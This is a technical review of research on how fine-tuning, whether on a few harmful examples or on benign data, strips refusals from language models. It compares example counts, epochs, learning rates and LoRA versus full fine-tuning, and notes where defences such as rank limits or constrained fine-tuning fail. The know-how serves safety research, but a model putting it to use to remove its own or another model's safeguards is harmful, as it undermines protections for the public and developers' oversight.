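The overall rate of harmful answers could rise gradually even if the model's response to each request changed abruptly, because some requests might change after two examples and others after thirty. The results for Llama 2 7B after 10 examples, with half the answers scoring 5 and the other half averaging about 2.2, would fit this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to track individual requests over small increases in the number of examples instead of comparing averages.

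Measurements taken during training are a partial substitute. *RefusalGuard* reports that the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B under standard fine-tuning rose without a sudden jump, from 7% at the start to 11%, 17%, 23%, 31% and finally 41% at successive checkpoints. But the checkpoints track the progress of training, not the number of distinct examples, and the final rate is far below the 69% to 75% that the same model reached in the 10-example test. The conditions were evidently different, so these measurements can't supply the missing rates between 0 and 10 examples.

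### What else changes with the number of examples

Training sets of different sizes usually differ in content too, and chance differences in content matter most in the smallest sets. Ten examples can't cover all 11 categories in the test set of Qi and colleagues, and a different ten might have left Llama 2 7B with a harmfulness rate well above or below 50%. With 100 examples, each one matters less. The published curve has only one figure for each set size, so it doesn't show this variation.

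Training sets of different sizes can also differ in quality. Yang and colleagues sampled all four of their sets from one pool of machine-written questions and answers, but they checked only the 100-example set by hand and corrected its language. This editing might explain some of the increase from 93.0% with 50 examples to 99.5% with 100.

Studies also differ in what they count as a "harmful example". Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 of their training examples the top score for harm. Yang and colleagues trained on ten categories, four of which were legal opinions, financial advice, health questions and government decisions. One sample question is how a landlord can lawfully evict a tenant. Qi and colleagues had left these four categories, except financial advice, out of their test set because models seldom refused them. A set of 100 examples from Yang and colleagues' ten categories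 may therefore contain considerably fewer than 100 harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

The number of training steps is the most systematic difference. When the number of examples increased from 10 to 50, Llama 2 7B's harmfulness rate rose by 30 points, but the number of steps also rose from 5 to 25.

Yang and colleagues used larger batches, so sets of 50 and 100 examples both need one step per epoch, while 500 examples need four and 2,000 need 16. They give the number of epochs only for the set of 100. If they trained for the same number of epochs on the set of 50, both sets took the same number of steps, and the rise in the violation rate from 93.0% with 50 examples to 99.5% with 100 must be due to the number of examples, their variety or the hand-checking.

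With the settings Qi and colleagues used, any set of up to 10 examples fits into one batch, so training takes five steps regardless of the set's size. An experimenter could use these settings to fill in the missing measurements below 10 examples, comparing 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples without changing the number of steps.

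## Epochs, batch size and learning rate

In the 2023 dose-response experiments, models trained on more examples also received more updates, so the curves partly reflect the amount of training. Experiments that vary the epochs, batch size or learning rate on a fixed set of examples suggest that more training can sometimes substitute for more examples.

### How far a weight can move

Each step begins by computing a gradient, a list of how steeply the loss changes as each weight changes. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by the learning rate times its entry in the gradient, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine the size of the move.

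Most developers train language models with Adam, a method that largely removes the dependence on steepness. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, a variant that can also shrink every weight slightly at each step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, with a correction because both start at zero. The change in the weight is

change = −η × m / (√v + ε)

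where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is 3 at every step, m and √v are both 3, and the weight moves by η. If the gradient is 0.003 at every step, both are 0.003, and the weight again moves by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero and the weight moves less. Over a run with a constant learning rate, a weight can therefore move by at most about

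learning rate × steps = learning rate × examples × epochs / batch size

Doubling the learning rate or the number of epochs doubles this limit. Doubling the batch size halves it, because training takes half as many steps and Adam doesn't make each step larger.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 10 harmful examples for five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Each weight could move by at most 0.00025, which is 1.25% of a weight of 0.02. Such small changes can still have a large effect if their effects add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a unit might add up 4,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its own weight. If every weight moves by 0.00025 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 1. If the directions are random, the sum typically changes by only about 0.016.

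The limit therefore can't predict how many refusals a model loses. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on the full Alpaca set of about 50,000 benign examples. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002, the run took roughly 390 steps and had a limit of 0.0078, about 30 times that of the five-step run. The harmfulness rate rose to only 16.1%, compared with 50.0% after the five steps on harmful examples.

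The formula is more accurate for short runs than for long ones. With Adam's usual averaging settings, an update can exceed the learning rate by about 1% at the fifth step and by about 23% at the 25th. In a run of thousands of steps, a weight whose gradient stays near zero and then grows can move by up to about seven times the learning rate in one step. If the learning rate changes during the run, as it does in many training programs, the limit is the sum of the rates over all steps. Under LoRA, the limit applies to the entries of the small added matrices, not to the change in the model's weights, so learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable.

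### Two runs with the same limit

Yang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 100 harmful examples for 25 steps, one per epoch, at a constant learning rate of 0.00001. The number of steps times the learning rate is 0.00025, the same as for the 10-example run by Qi and colleagues, but the results were very different.

| Experiment | Harmful examples | Steps | Learning rate | Learning rate × steps | Result |
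|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 50.0% harmfulness rate |
| Qi and colleagues | 50 | 25 | 0.00005 | 0.00125 | 80.3% harmfulness rate |
| Qi and colleagues | 100 | 50 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 80.0% harmfulness rate |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 | 25 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 98.5% violation rate |

The comparison assumes that Qi and colleagues kept their learning rate constant and that Yang and colleagues, who do not name their optimizer, used a form of Adam.

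Yang and colleagues' looser measure probably explains about half of the 48.5-point gap. Their 13B model had a violation rate of 99.5%, but only 76% of its answers got the highest grade of harm. If the same proportion held for the 7B model, about 75% of its answers would have got the highest grade, leaving roughly 25 points of the gap unexplained.

The content of the examples could account for most of the rest. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10 different examples, none of them explicitly harmful, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The harmfulness rate was 72.1%, 22 points higher than after training on the 10 harmful examples. This experiment also used a different system prompt and a different format for the test requests, so the difference may not be due entirely to the training data. Still, two runs with the same number of examples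 and the same limit on how far the weights can move can produce very different harmfulness rates.

The number of examples may also matter. Each step in Yang and colleagues' run used the average gradient over all 100 examples. Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient specific to one request and keep the parts that all the examples share, such as a push towards complying. With only 10 examples, more of each step would go into fitting those particular answers. Yang and colleagues' run also recalculated the direction 25 times over the same distance, while Qi and colleagues' run did so only five times. These explanations are plausible, but the two experiments also used different test questions and training data, so the remaining gap can't be divided among the causes.

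Of the two runs on 100 examples, Yang and colleagues' had a tenth of the limit of Qi and colleagues', yet its estimated share of top-grade answers was close, at about 75% compared with 80.0%. Yang and colleagues trained the 13B model for only 15 epochs, which gives a limit of 0.00015, and it too had almost no refusals left. With 100 examples, Llama 2 models therefore seem to have reached the plateau after far less training than Qi and colleagues gave theirs.

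### Repeating the same examples

Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs in their 100-example experiment and found that it made little difference, as expected if 50 steps were more than Llama 2 7B needed. At their batch size, even one epoch takes 10 steps, twice as many as the entire 10-example run, so the experiment had little chance of measuring the model before the plateau.

Training on their 10 examples without explicitly harmful content gave a much clearer result. Both models had a harmfulness rate of 0% beforehand. The rates afterwards, in per cent, were as follows:

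| Model | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.3 | 49.1 | 87.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 54.2 | 72.1 | 68.2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept nearly all its refusals after three epochs on this dataset but lost most of them after 10. By then it was almost as compliant as after five epochs on 10 explicitly harmful examples, which had produced a compliance rate of 88.8%. The three-epoch result alone would have made the dataset look nearly harmless. OpenAI chose the batch size and learning rate, so the number of steps is unknown. Ten epochs would be 100 steps at a batch size of 1, but only 10 at a batch size of 10.

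Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B took one step per epoch. Between the third and fifth steps, its harmfulness rate rose by 18 percentage points, or 59 of the 330 requests. Over the next five steps, the number of harmful responses fell by 13, which is within sampling error. Repeating the data therefore made this model more harmful only up to about the fifth epoch, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was still changing between the fifth and the tenth.

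The loss formula helps explain why repeating the same examples eventually stops having an effect. For each token in a training answer, the size of the gradient on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Over thousands of steps, Adam would compensate for smaller gradients, but in a short run its average of squared gradients still includes the large early ones, so the updates shrink as the model learns its examples.

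Newer models have resisted this kind of data better. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families on 100 examples made to the same pattern. After 20 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 4.3% and 22.8%, much lower than in the 2023 results, despite ten times as many examples and at least twice as many epochs. Better alignment training may not be the only reason, because Goel and colleagues also mainly used LoRA and a different judge model.

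After 20 epochs on 300 explicitly harmful examples, the same five models had attack success rates between 96.3% and 97.3%. The training examples came from HEx-PHI, whose current version has only 300 requests, so the test apparently repeated requests from the training set. But the models also answered 74% to 75% of SORRY-Bench requests harmfully, so the loss of refusals extended well beyond the training data.

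At a batch size of 8, those 20 epochs amount to 760 steps. The result of such a long run suggests that heavy repetition does not always make models too incoherent to give harmful answers. Overfitting may reduce measured harm less when the model overfits to harmful answers.

### More epochs on benign data

Benign training sets contain no harmful answers to overfit, and training on them for more epochs can lower the measured harm. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca for more epochs, harmfulness did not necessarily keep rising.

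Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with four newer Llama and Qwen models, which they tested after each of five epochs of LoRA training. The harmfulness rate generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, the two 8B models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen3 4B, which had started with a high rate, was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, ended with a higher average harmfulness rate.

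The size of the remaining change depended on the task. On the four tasks with checkable answers, the most accurate version of Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness rate between 3.6% and 7.8%, compared with 5.1% before training. For Llama 3.2 1B, the range was about 11% to 17%, compared with 9.4%. Each figure is for the combination of epoch and LoRA settings with the highest accuracy, which a practitioner might deploy, rather than the point in training when the model was most harmful.

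Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider the cause of the recovery unclear. Mislabelled one-word answers make it harder to interpret for some tasks, and so does the choice of measure. In the Alpaca runs with Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. This may partly explain why Fraser and colleagues, who measured compliance, found no comparable recovery.

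Because of this kind of recovery, a single test can also be misleading. A developer who tests only after the first epoch could overestimate the lasting damage from benign data. Testing only at the end would miss the earlier peak, and the developer might release an intermediate version without knowing it was less safe.

### Learning rate and batch size

Higher learning rates have had a more consistent effect. Qi and colleagues used Meta's recommended settings for their main Alpaca experiment, then tried a higher learning rate of 0.00005 and smaller batches of 16, 32 and 64. Both changes generally increased the harmfulness rate of Llama 2 7B. The researchers suggested that larger and less stable updates might push the model further from its original alignment.

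The effect of batch size may simply come from the extra steps that smaller batches take per epoch. An epoch at a batch size of 16 takes eight times as many steps as one at 128. Combined with the higher learning rate, that makes the limit on how far a weight can move 20 times as high. Smaller batches also make gradients noisier, but an experiment can't separate the effect of that noise from the effect of the extra steps unless every run stops after the same number of steps, rather than the same number of epochs.

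Increasing the batch size may raise harmfulness over some ranges and lower it over others. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness was highest at intermediate batch sizes, whereas it rose with the learning rate and then levelled off.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate more broadly in *DataRx*. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven benign tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate reduced safety substantially more in all three models and on most tasks. Mistral 7B became considerably less safe even at the lower rate. Its attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was already 65.5% before training, compared with 12.75% and 9.5% for the other two models.

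The higher learning rate also usually gave better accuracy on the task itself. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy may therefore unintentionally choose the learning rate that weakens refusals most. Earlier work had concluded that benign users were unlikely to produce harmful models by accident, but *DataRx* suggests that the cautious learning rates and better-aligned starting models used in that work may have hidden the risk.

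These results and those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues have opposite implications for selecting models by accuracy. Checkpoints from later epochs tended to be both more accurate and safer than those from the first epochs, while models trained at higher learning rates tended to be more accurate but less safe. Yet more epochs and a higher learning rate both increase the product of learning rate and steps. One possible reason for the difference is that a small update follows the local slope of the loss, whereas a large one can overshoot and disturb behaviour unrelated to the task. Later small steps can correct some of the disturbance, but only if doing so lowers the loss on the training data.

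The learning rate also affects how well protective training methods work. Goel and colleagues compared two such methods during harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 3B, using four learning rates from 0.0000002 to 0.0002. Constrained fine-tuning penalises changes to the model's predictions, most strongly for the first few tokens of an answer, and it became much less effective at the higher rates. Their own method strengthens a similar penalty whenever a separate detector rates the training batch as risky, and it kept the attack success rate low at all four rates.

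This range spans three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, although Goel and colleagues describe it as two. The comparison covers the two protective methods but not ordinary fine-tuning. The results at the higher learning rates are more meaningful, because at the lowest rates an attack success rate close to the starting value could mean that the training had barely changed the model.

*AsFT* (2025) similarly found that two defences that rely on safety data worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers quickly became more common outside it. A defence tested at one learning rate may therefore protect a model much less if the user chooses another.

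### When repetition can replace examples

If training stops before a model has learned what its examples have in common, more epochs on the same examples can substitute for new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo had not yet learned this after three epochs on 10 examples, and seven more epochs on the same 10 raised its harmfulness rate by 80 points. Limiting the number of uploaded examples would therefore have been a weak safeguard for a fine-tuning service that let customers choose the number of epochs.

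Once a model has learned the shared pattern, repeating the examples adds little. Llama 2 7B had learned it by about the fifth pass over the 10 examples, and with 100 harmful examples the number of epochs hardly mattered. The low rates among the newer models after 20 epochs suggest that repetition also can't make up for content that doesn't push a particular model towards compliance.

It is still unknown how far repeating explicitly harmful examples can substitute for adding new ones. Training Llama 2 7B for 25 steps on the same 10 examples would test this. If the rate matched the roughly 80% reached after 25 steps on 50 examples, the extra steps would explain the whole rise between the two set sizes, and the curve for this model would measure the effect of the amount of training. If the rate stayed near 50%, the model would have needed the 40 additional examples. Until someone makes that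 comparison, the half-effect point of about 10 examples applies only to five epochs at those settings, and longer training might lower it.

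## LoRA rank, and LoRA against full fine-tuning

Experiments on safety collapse also differ in how many parameters they train. Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their main results, including the dose-response curve for Llama 2 7B Chat, and covered parameter-efficient methods in an appendix. Many later researchers used LoRA, which typically trains less than 1% as many parameters. The published comparisons give little evidence that LoRA needs more harmful examples than full fine-tuning to remove refusals, or that adapters of the lowest rank need the most, as we would expect if training fewer parameters protected refusals.

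### The low-rank update

For each weight matrix that LoRA adapts, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

Here W is the original matrix, and A and B are the two small trained matrices, together called an adapter. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The experimenter chooses the rank r before training, along with α, a constant that scales the product.

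A matrix of this size contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 8, A and B contain 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 in total, 0.39% as many as in the full matrix. The total grows in proportion to the rank, from 8,192 at rank 1 to 524,288 at rank 64.

The rank also limits what the adapter can do with an input. If the matrix's input x is a list of 4,096 numbers, the adapter adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the output. A condenses x into r numbers, and B expands these into 4,096 again. At rank 1, the adapter computes a single number from the input, multiplies one fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the output. This would be a severe handicap in learning a new language, but perhaps not in removing refusals, if they depend on only a few directions in the model's internal state.

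At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the aligned original. The gradient for A is also zero at the first step because it is proportional to B. In a run of only a few steps, A usually stays close to its random starting values and most of the learning happens in B.

LoRA's main advantage is that it saves memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, Adam's two running averages per weight would take 560 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. With LoRA, Adam needs these averages only for the adapter, and the fixed weights can be stored in a compressed form.

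### What changes along with the rank

Changing the LoRA rank r can also change the size of the updates, which makes the effect of rank hard to isolate. The product BA is a sum of r products, each combining one column of B with one row of A. In the first steps, Adam moves every entry of B by about the learning rate, whatever the rank, so r columns together reduce the loss about r times as much as one column would. LoRA scales BA by α/r, which cancels this growth if α stays fixed. But many practitioners raise α with the rank, often by setting it to twice r. Going from rank 8 to rank 64 then makes the first updates about eight times as large. If the larger adapter removes more refusals, this may be due to the larger updates rather than the higher rank.

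The choice of weight matrices to adapt matters too. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with seven large weight matrices in each. Rank-8 adapters on all of these matrices contain about 20 million trainable numbers. Adapting only two matrices per layer, a common choice, reduces this to 4.2 million, and adapting a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix reduces it to 65,536. A researcher could describe any of the three as "rank-8 LoRA". Rank-1 adapters on every matrix contain about 2.5 million trainable numbers, 38 times as many as the rank-8 adapter on the single matrix.

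A comparison with full fine-tuning also requires a suitable learning rate for each method. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which an earlier procedure had removed hazardous knowledge of biology. Raising the learning rate 30-fold was enough to cut the steps needed to recover the knowledge from 120 to 20. They measured knowledge, not refusals, but a poorly chosen learning rate could create a similar gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

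### LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported the best-known early result with LoRA in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They trained the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, and Mixtral, on machine-written harmful requests and answers. Storing the fixed weights in 8 bits each reduced the memory needed for the 70B model to about 70 to 80 gigabytes, so one GPU was enough. Generating the data and renting the GPU cost less than $200.

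Lermen and colleagues measured refusals on the 520 AdvBench requests and on RefusalBench, a set they wrote because they found AdvBench too limited. The main part of RefusalBench has 783 requests in seven categories of misuse. The original 70B model refused almost every AdvBench request and 744 (95%) of the 783 RefusalBench requests. After training, it refused five requests from each set (1.0% of AdvBench and 0.6% of RefusalBench).

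The researchers also asked the model 103 questions about copyright, which the training data did not cover. Including these raised the refusal rate on RefusalBench from 0.6% to 1.9%, which implies that the model refused about 12 of the 103, a higher rate than on the other questions but still a low one.

The researchers detected refusals by phrase matching. For the trained 70B model on RefusalBench, a person also read all 886 answers and added any refusals that phrase matching had missed. The refusal counts don't measure how useful the answers were. Scores on two tests of general ability rose by one percentage point each, so the training had not damaged the model's general ability.

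This result shows that LoRA can remove nearly all refusals from a large model, but not how much fine-tuning that takes. Lermen and colleagues withheld the dataset and their exact methods to make misuse harder, and their description of the method gives neither the rank nor the number of examples. It also includes no full fine-tuning of the same models for comparison.

*Safe LoRA* (2024), which proposes a defence, allows a rough comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Without the defence, Llama 2 Chat trained with LoRA on purely harmful data had an average harmfulness score of 4.66 and an attack success rate of 95.76%. Qi and colleagues measured an average of 4.54 out of 5 after full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The averages are close, but both are near the top of the scale, so a difference in how much training each method needs would be hard to see.

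### The same examples with both methods

Gong, Ran and colleagues made a better comparison in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025). They trained three models with both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same examples. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Beaver 7B, a research model that its developers aligned by reinforcement learning. The training data were two sets of 100 examples and a sample of 10 from each. One set came from Yang and colleagues. The other, which the researchers call HS, paired harmful requests from a different collection with machine-written answers.

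They trained three models for each combination, tested them on 50 StrongREJECT requests and labelled the answers with the HarmBench classifier. Before training, the attack success rate was 2% for Llama 2, 40% for Beaver and 64% for Mistral. The table shows the average increase in this rate, in percentage points.

| Training set | Llama 2, full | Llama 2, LoRA | Beaver, full | Beaver, LoRA | Mistral, full | Mistral, LoRA |
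|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 100 examples | 59.3 | 73.3 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, 10 examples | 32.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| HS, 100 examples | 85.3 | 86.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| HS, 10 examples | 41.3 | 88.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 27.3 | 24.7 |

With 100 examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by less than three points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, LoRA did more damage. Mistral is the least informative model here, because its rate could rise by only 36 points and even 10 examples produced most of that rise.

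With 10 examples, whether LoRA or full fine-tuning raised Llama 2's attack success rate more depended on which examples were used. LoRA raised it by 47 points more than full fine-tuning on the HS examples, but by 26 points less on Yang and colleagues' examples. The standard deviation between repeat runs was only about four to five points, so chance in training doesn't explain either gap.

Full fine-tuning gave fairly consistent results on Llama 2. Ten examples produced 54% of the increase seen at 100 examples for one set and 48% for the other. This agrees with the curve of Qi and colleagues, who also used full fine-tuning and found about half the effect at 10 examples. With LoRA, 10 examples produced 8% of the 100-example increase for one set and slightly more than all of it for the HS set, so LoRA's half-effect point on the HS set must be below 10.

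The LoRA adapter evidently had enough capacity to remove most of Llama 2's refusals, but training on the 10 examples alone had not done so. Gong and colleagues repeated the training on the same examples from Yang and colleagues, adding one of two adversarial system prompts during both training and testing. The increase for Llama 2 rose from 6.0 points to 61.3 with one prompt and 83.3 with the other. Neither prompt had any such effect on the original model.

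The choice of examples also mattered. Yang and colleagues' set covers some subjects that aligned models rarely refuse. When Gong and colleagues picked 10 examples from it whose requests all three original models had refused, LoRA raised Llama 2's rate by 47.3 points, with a standard deviation of 22 points across three runs. A single draw of 10 examples is therefore a poor basis for ranking training methods, even with several seeds.

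Gong and colleagues also varied the learning rate and number of epochs for LoRA and five other methods that train few parameters. Attacks with larger training sets worked over a wider range of settings. With LoRA, learning rates that were too high severely damaged the model's general ability, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. They did not include full fine-tuning in this sweep, so we can't tell from their data how it would compare with LoRA on 10 examples if each method had its best settings.

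### Other methods and newer models

Gong and colleagues' results with other methods show that the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to the damage. One method, (IA)³, learns only factors that scale some of the signals inside the model. In its usual form it trains about 0.6 million parameters in a 7B model, a quarter as many as rank-1 LoRA on every large matrix. Training on the 100 HS examples with (IA)³ still raised Llama 2's attack success rate by 70.0 points. Prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, raised it by 44.7 points.

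These results show that limiting fine-tuning to a very small number of a model's parameters doesn't reliably protect its refusals. They don't show what a low-rank update can do, because scaling the rows of a matrix can change it in many independent directions at once. (IA)³ also hurt general ability in some cases. With 10 HS examples, it lowered Llama 2's average accuracy on ordinary tasks by 10.9 points, compared with 0.9 points for LoRA.

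Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied newer models and varied the number of examples in smaller steps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B with six methods on harmful questions from 13 categories, using 1 to 30 examples per category. They then tested the models on 1,900 questions and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three classifier models labeled it unsafe.

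LoRA needed the fewest examples of the six small-parameter methods. One example per category (13 in total) greatly increased unsafe answers for every model except Gemma 2, and the rate levelled off at about five per category (65 in total). AdaLoRA, a variant that divides the available rank among the matrices during training, worked more gradually. (IA)³ had little effect at any number of examples, unlike in the earlier experiment on Llama 2. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether LoRA needs fewer examples than full fine-tuning does.

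In this study, ordinary LoRA training did not remove Gemma 2's refusals even with 390 examples, but ORPO did. ORPO rewards the model for preferring a harmful answer to a refusal, instead of only training it to imitate the harmful answer. It also trained an adapter here, so the adapter's capacity was probably not the obstacle. Yet in the *RefusalGuard* experiments, ordinary LoRA training on 10 examples removed most of the refusals of the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Differences in training settings, examples or labelling could explain the conflicting results, and any of them may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

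In these experiments, LoRA lowered the four models' average score on four tests of general ability from 74.7 to 68.5, which Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute to slightly worse instruction-following. AdaLoRA and ORPO lowered it by about one point. Lermen and colleagues had found no loss in their 70B model, so the loss evidently depends on the model and the training.

### When most of the data is benign

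LoRA may be more sensitive than full fine-tuning to a few harmful examples in a larger training set. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The LoRA versions had consistently higher attack success rates than the fully fine-tuned versions trained on identical data, although the two were about equally helpful. The paper suggests that LoRA learns more effectively from small datasets and so picks up the unsafe examples more readily. When the researchers removed the harmful examples and retrained the models, the two methods gave similar results, which is consistent with this explanation.

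*SPQR* (2025), a newer study of image generators, found the opposite tendency with benign data. Models fine-tuned with LoRA often kept at least as much of their safety as fully fine-tuned ones. The proposed explanation is that the adapter changes only a small part of the parameter space, which leaves much of the earlier safety training intact.

The two results are compatible. Training on harmful examples directly rewards unsafe answers, so an efficient fine-tuning method will learn them. When the examples are benign, any lost safety is a side effect, and a method that changes less of the model may cause fewer side effects. But neither study tested the refusals of a text-only model, and image generators may not behave like chat assistants.

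### Experiments that vary the rank

*SPQR* also compared ranks 4, 8 and 16, and models lost more safety at higher ranks. This fits the idea that a smaller adapter protects a model, but the training data was benign. If α rose with the rank, larger updates alone could explain the difference.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) varied the rank in the reverse task, using LoRA to make models safer. Rank had only a slight effect, though very large ranks could weaken the improvement in safety and very small ones could reduce general ability more. In a further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the number of independent directions the trained update used always equalled the rank.

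A LoRA update can't use more directions than its rank, but it can use fewer. Training evidently spread the change over every available direction. Since performance depended so little on rank, many of these directions may have been unnecessary. The size of an adapter that removes refusals is therefore a poor estimate of the smallest adapter that could do so.

*SaLoRA* (2025) examined the internal activations of Llama 2 7B Chat after LoRA training at several ranks. The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, to distinguish unsafe prompts with safe responses from harmless ones. The probe's accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer when they applied it to the LoRA-trained models. Low-rank updates can therefore shift safety-related activations throughout a model. But a probe can also fail because the model now encodes the same information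 in a different direction, so the drop doesn't measure how many refusals the model lost.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested the widest range of ranks, from 4 to 512, but it studied corrupted training data rather than the removal of refusals. Adapters below a certain rank were much more vulnerable to corruption meant to lower performance generally, while higher ranks were more vulnerable to corruption meant to install a backdoor. Performance on clean data was stable at all ranks.

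Harmful fine-tuning consistently teaches one behaviour, as a backdoor does, but the behaviour has no special trigger, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The paper's findings therefore don't predict whether a higher rank would remove refusals faster. They also make it unlikely that one rule covers all kinds of harmful data.

None of these experiments measures how many refusals a language model loses to harmful fine-tuning when only the LoRA rank changes. Such a test would need to use a suitable learning rate for each rank and adapt the same matrices throughout. It would also need a dose near the half-effect point, because with 100 examples every rank might reach the plateau.

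### Whether a small adapter can protect refusals

The available evidence suggests that any LoRA rank in ordinary use is high enough to remove refusals. The cases where LoRA failed to remove them don't seem to result from limited adapter capacity. A system prompt overcame the failure in Llama 2, and an adapter trained with a different loss removed Gemma 2's refusals. Researchers have also produced broad misbehaviour with rank-1 adapters.

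The training sets are also so small that a rank-1 adapter is unlikely to run out of storage capacity. According to Gong and colleagues, the 10 HS examples average about 113 tokens each, or 1,128 in total. Rank-1 adapters on all the large matrices of Llama 2 7B would have more than 2,000 trainable parameters for each of those tokens, and about 200 per token for the 100 examples. A rank-1 adapter could still fail if removing refusals required several independent changes to the same matrix, and only a direct test at very low ranks could rule that out.

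There is also no good evidence that LoRA generally needs more harmful examples than full fine-tuning. With 100 examples the two methods do similar damage, and with 10, which one does more damage depends on the examples. The number of harmful examples needed to remove a closed model's refusals therefore depends little on whether the provider trains all the weights or only an adapter. A fine-tuning service could save memory by limiting customers to small adapters, but it should not count that limit as a safeguard.

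Lermen and colleagues proposed that developers could try to guarantee that a model keeps its refusals under LoRA training up to a stated rank. This would protect a fine-tuning service that enforces the limit. It would protect open-weight models much less, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose a higher rank or train every weight.

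## Whether training on one kind of harm removes refusals for others

Harmful training sets usually cover several subjects, such as fraud, hate speech and malware, and most tests average over many subjects too. An average can't show whether a model has stopped refusing only the kinds of harmful request it was trained to answer, or harmful requests in general. To find out, researchers train on some kinds of harm and test on others.

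### Two hypotheses

Harmful fine-tuning might teach a model particular skills, or it might switch off refusing in general. In the first case, a model trained on answers about fraud would answer questions about fraud but still refuse questions about weapons. In the second, it would answer questions about weapons too, using knowledge it already had.

A simple way to compare the two hypotheses is to divide one increase in harmful answers by another:

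carry-over = increase on held-out categories / increase on trained categories

Suppose training on fraud raises a model's attack success rate on fraud from 2% to 92%. If its rate on weapons rises from 2% to 5%, the carry-over is 3/90, or about 0.03, which fits the skills hypothesis. If it rises to 90% instead, the carry-over is 88/90, or about 0.98, which fits a general switch. A value in between would suggest that different kinds of refusal are partly connected.

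The hypotheses also differ on how much variety matters. If each category is a separate skill, 100 examples spread over ten categories should remove more refusals overall than 100 examples from two. If training turns off a general switch, the number of categories should make little difference.

Neither comparison is conclusive when the model is trained on many harmful examples. Removing refusals might take more examples for held-out categories than for trained ones, but refusal rates for both could have leveled off after 100 examples, which would hide the difference.

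### Categories left out of training

Yang and colleagues trained on ten categories of questions and tested only on three others: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. After training on 100 examples, all eight models had violation rates of at least 98% on these held-out categories. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the rate rose by 99.5 points. The rate on a trained category can't rise by more than 100 points, so this model's carry-over (the held-out increase divided by the trained increase) was at least 0.995. After 50 examples, it was at least 0.93.

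These figures count strongly against the skills hypothesis, although the training and held-out categories are not fully separate. The training categories included fraud, economic harm and physical harm. One of Yang and colleagues' sample questions for physical harm is about hacking into a city's water supply, which is close to the held-out category of malware. Hate speech is further from the training subjects, but the 13B model lost its refusals there too, since it refused only one of the 200 test questions on average. On ToxiGen, a separate test of hateful language about social groups, the toxicity of this model's text rose about 30-fold.

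In another experiment on the same model, Yang and colleagues kept the total at 100 examples and changed the number of categories, so each category had about 50 examples when there were two and about 10 when there were ten. They automatically scored the model's answers for harmfulness and for how much people would be expected to like them.

| Training categories | Harmfulness score | Increase over two categories |
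|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0138 | – |
| 4 | 0.0142 | 3% |
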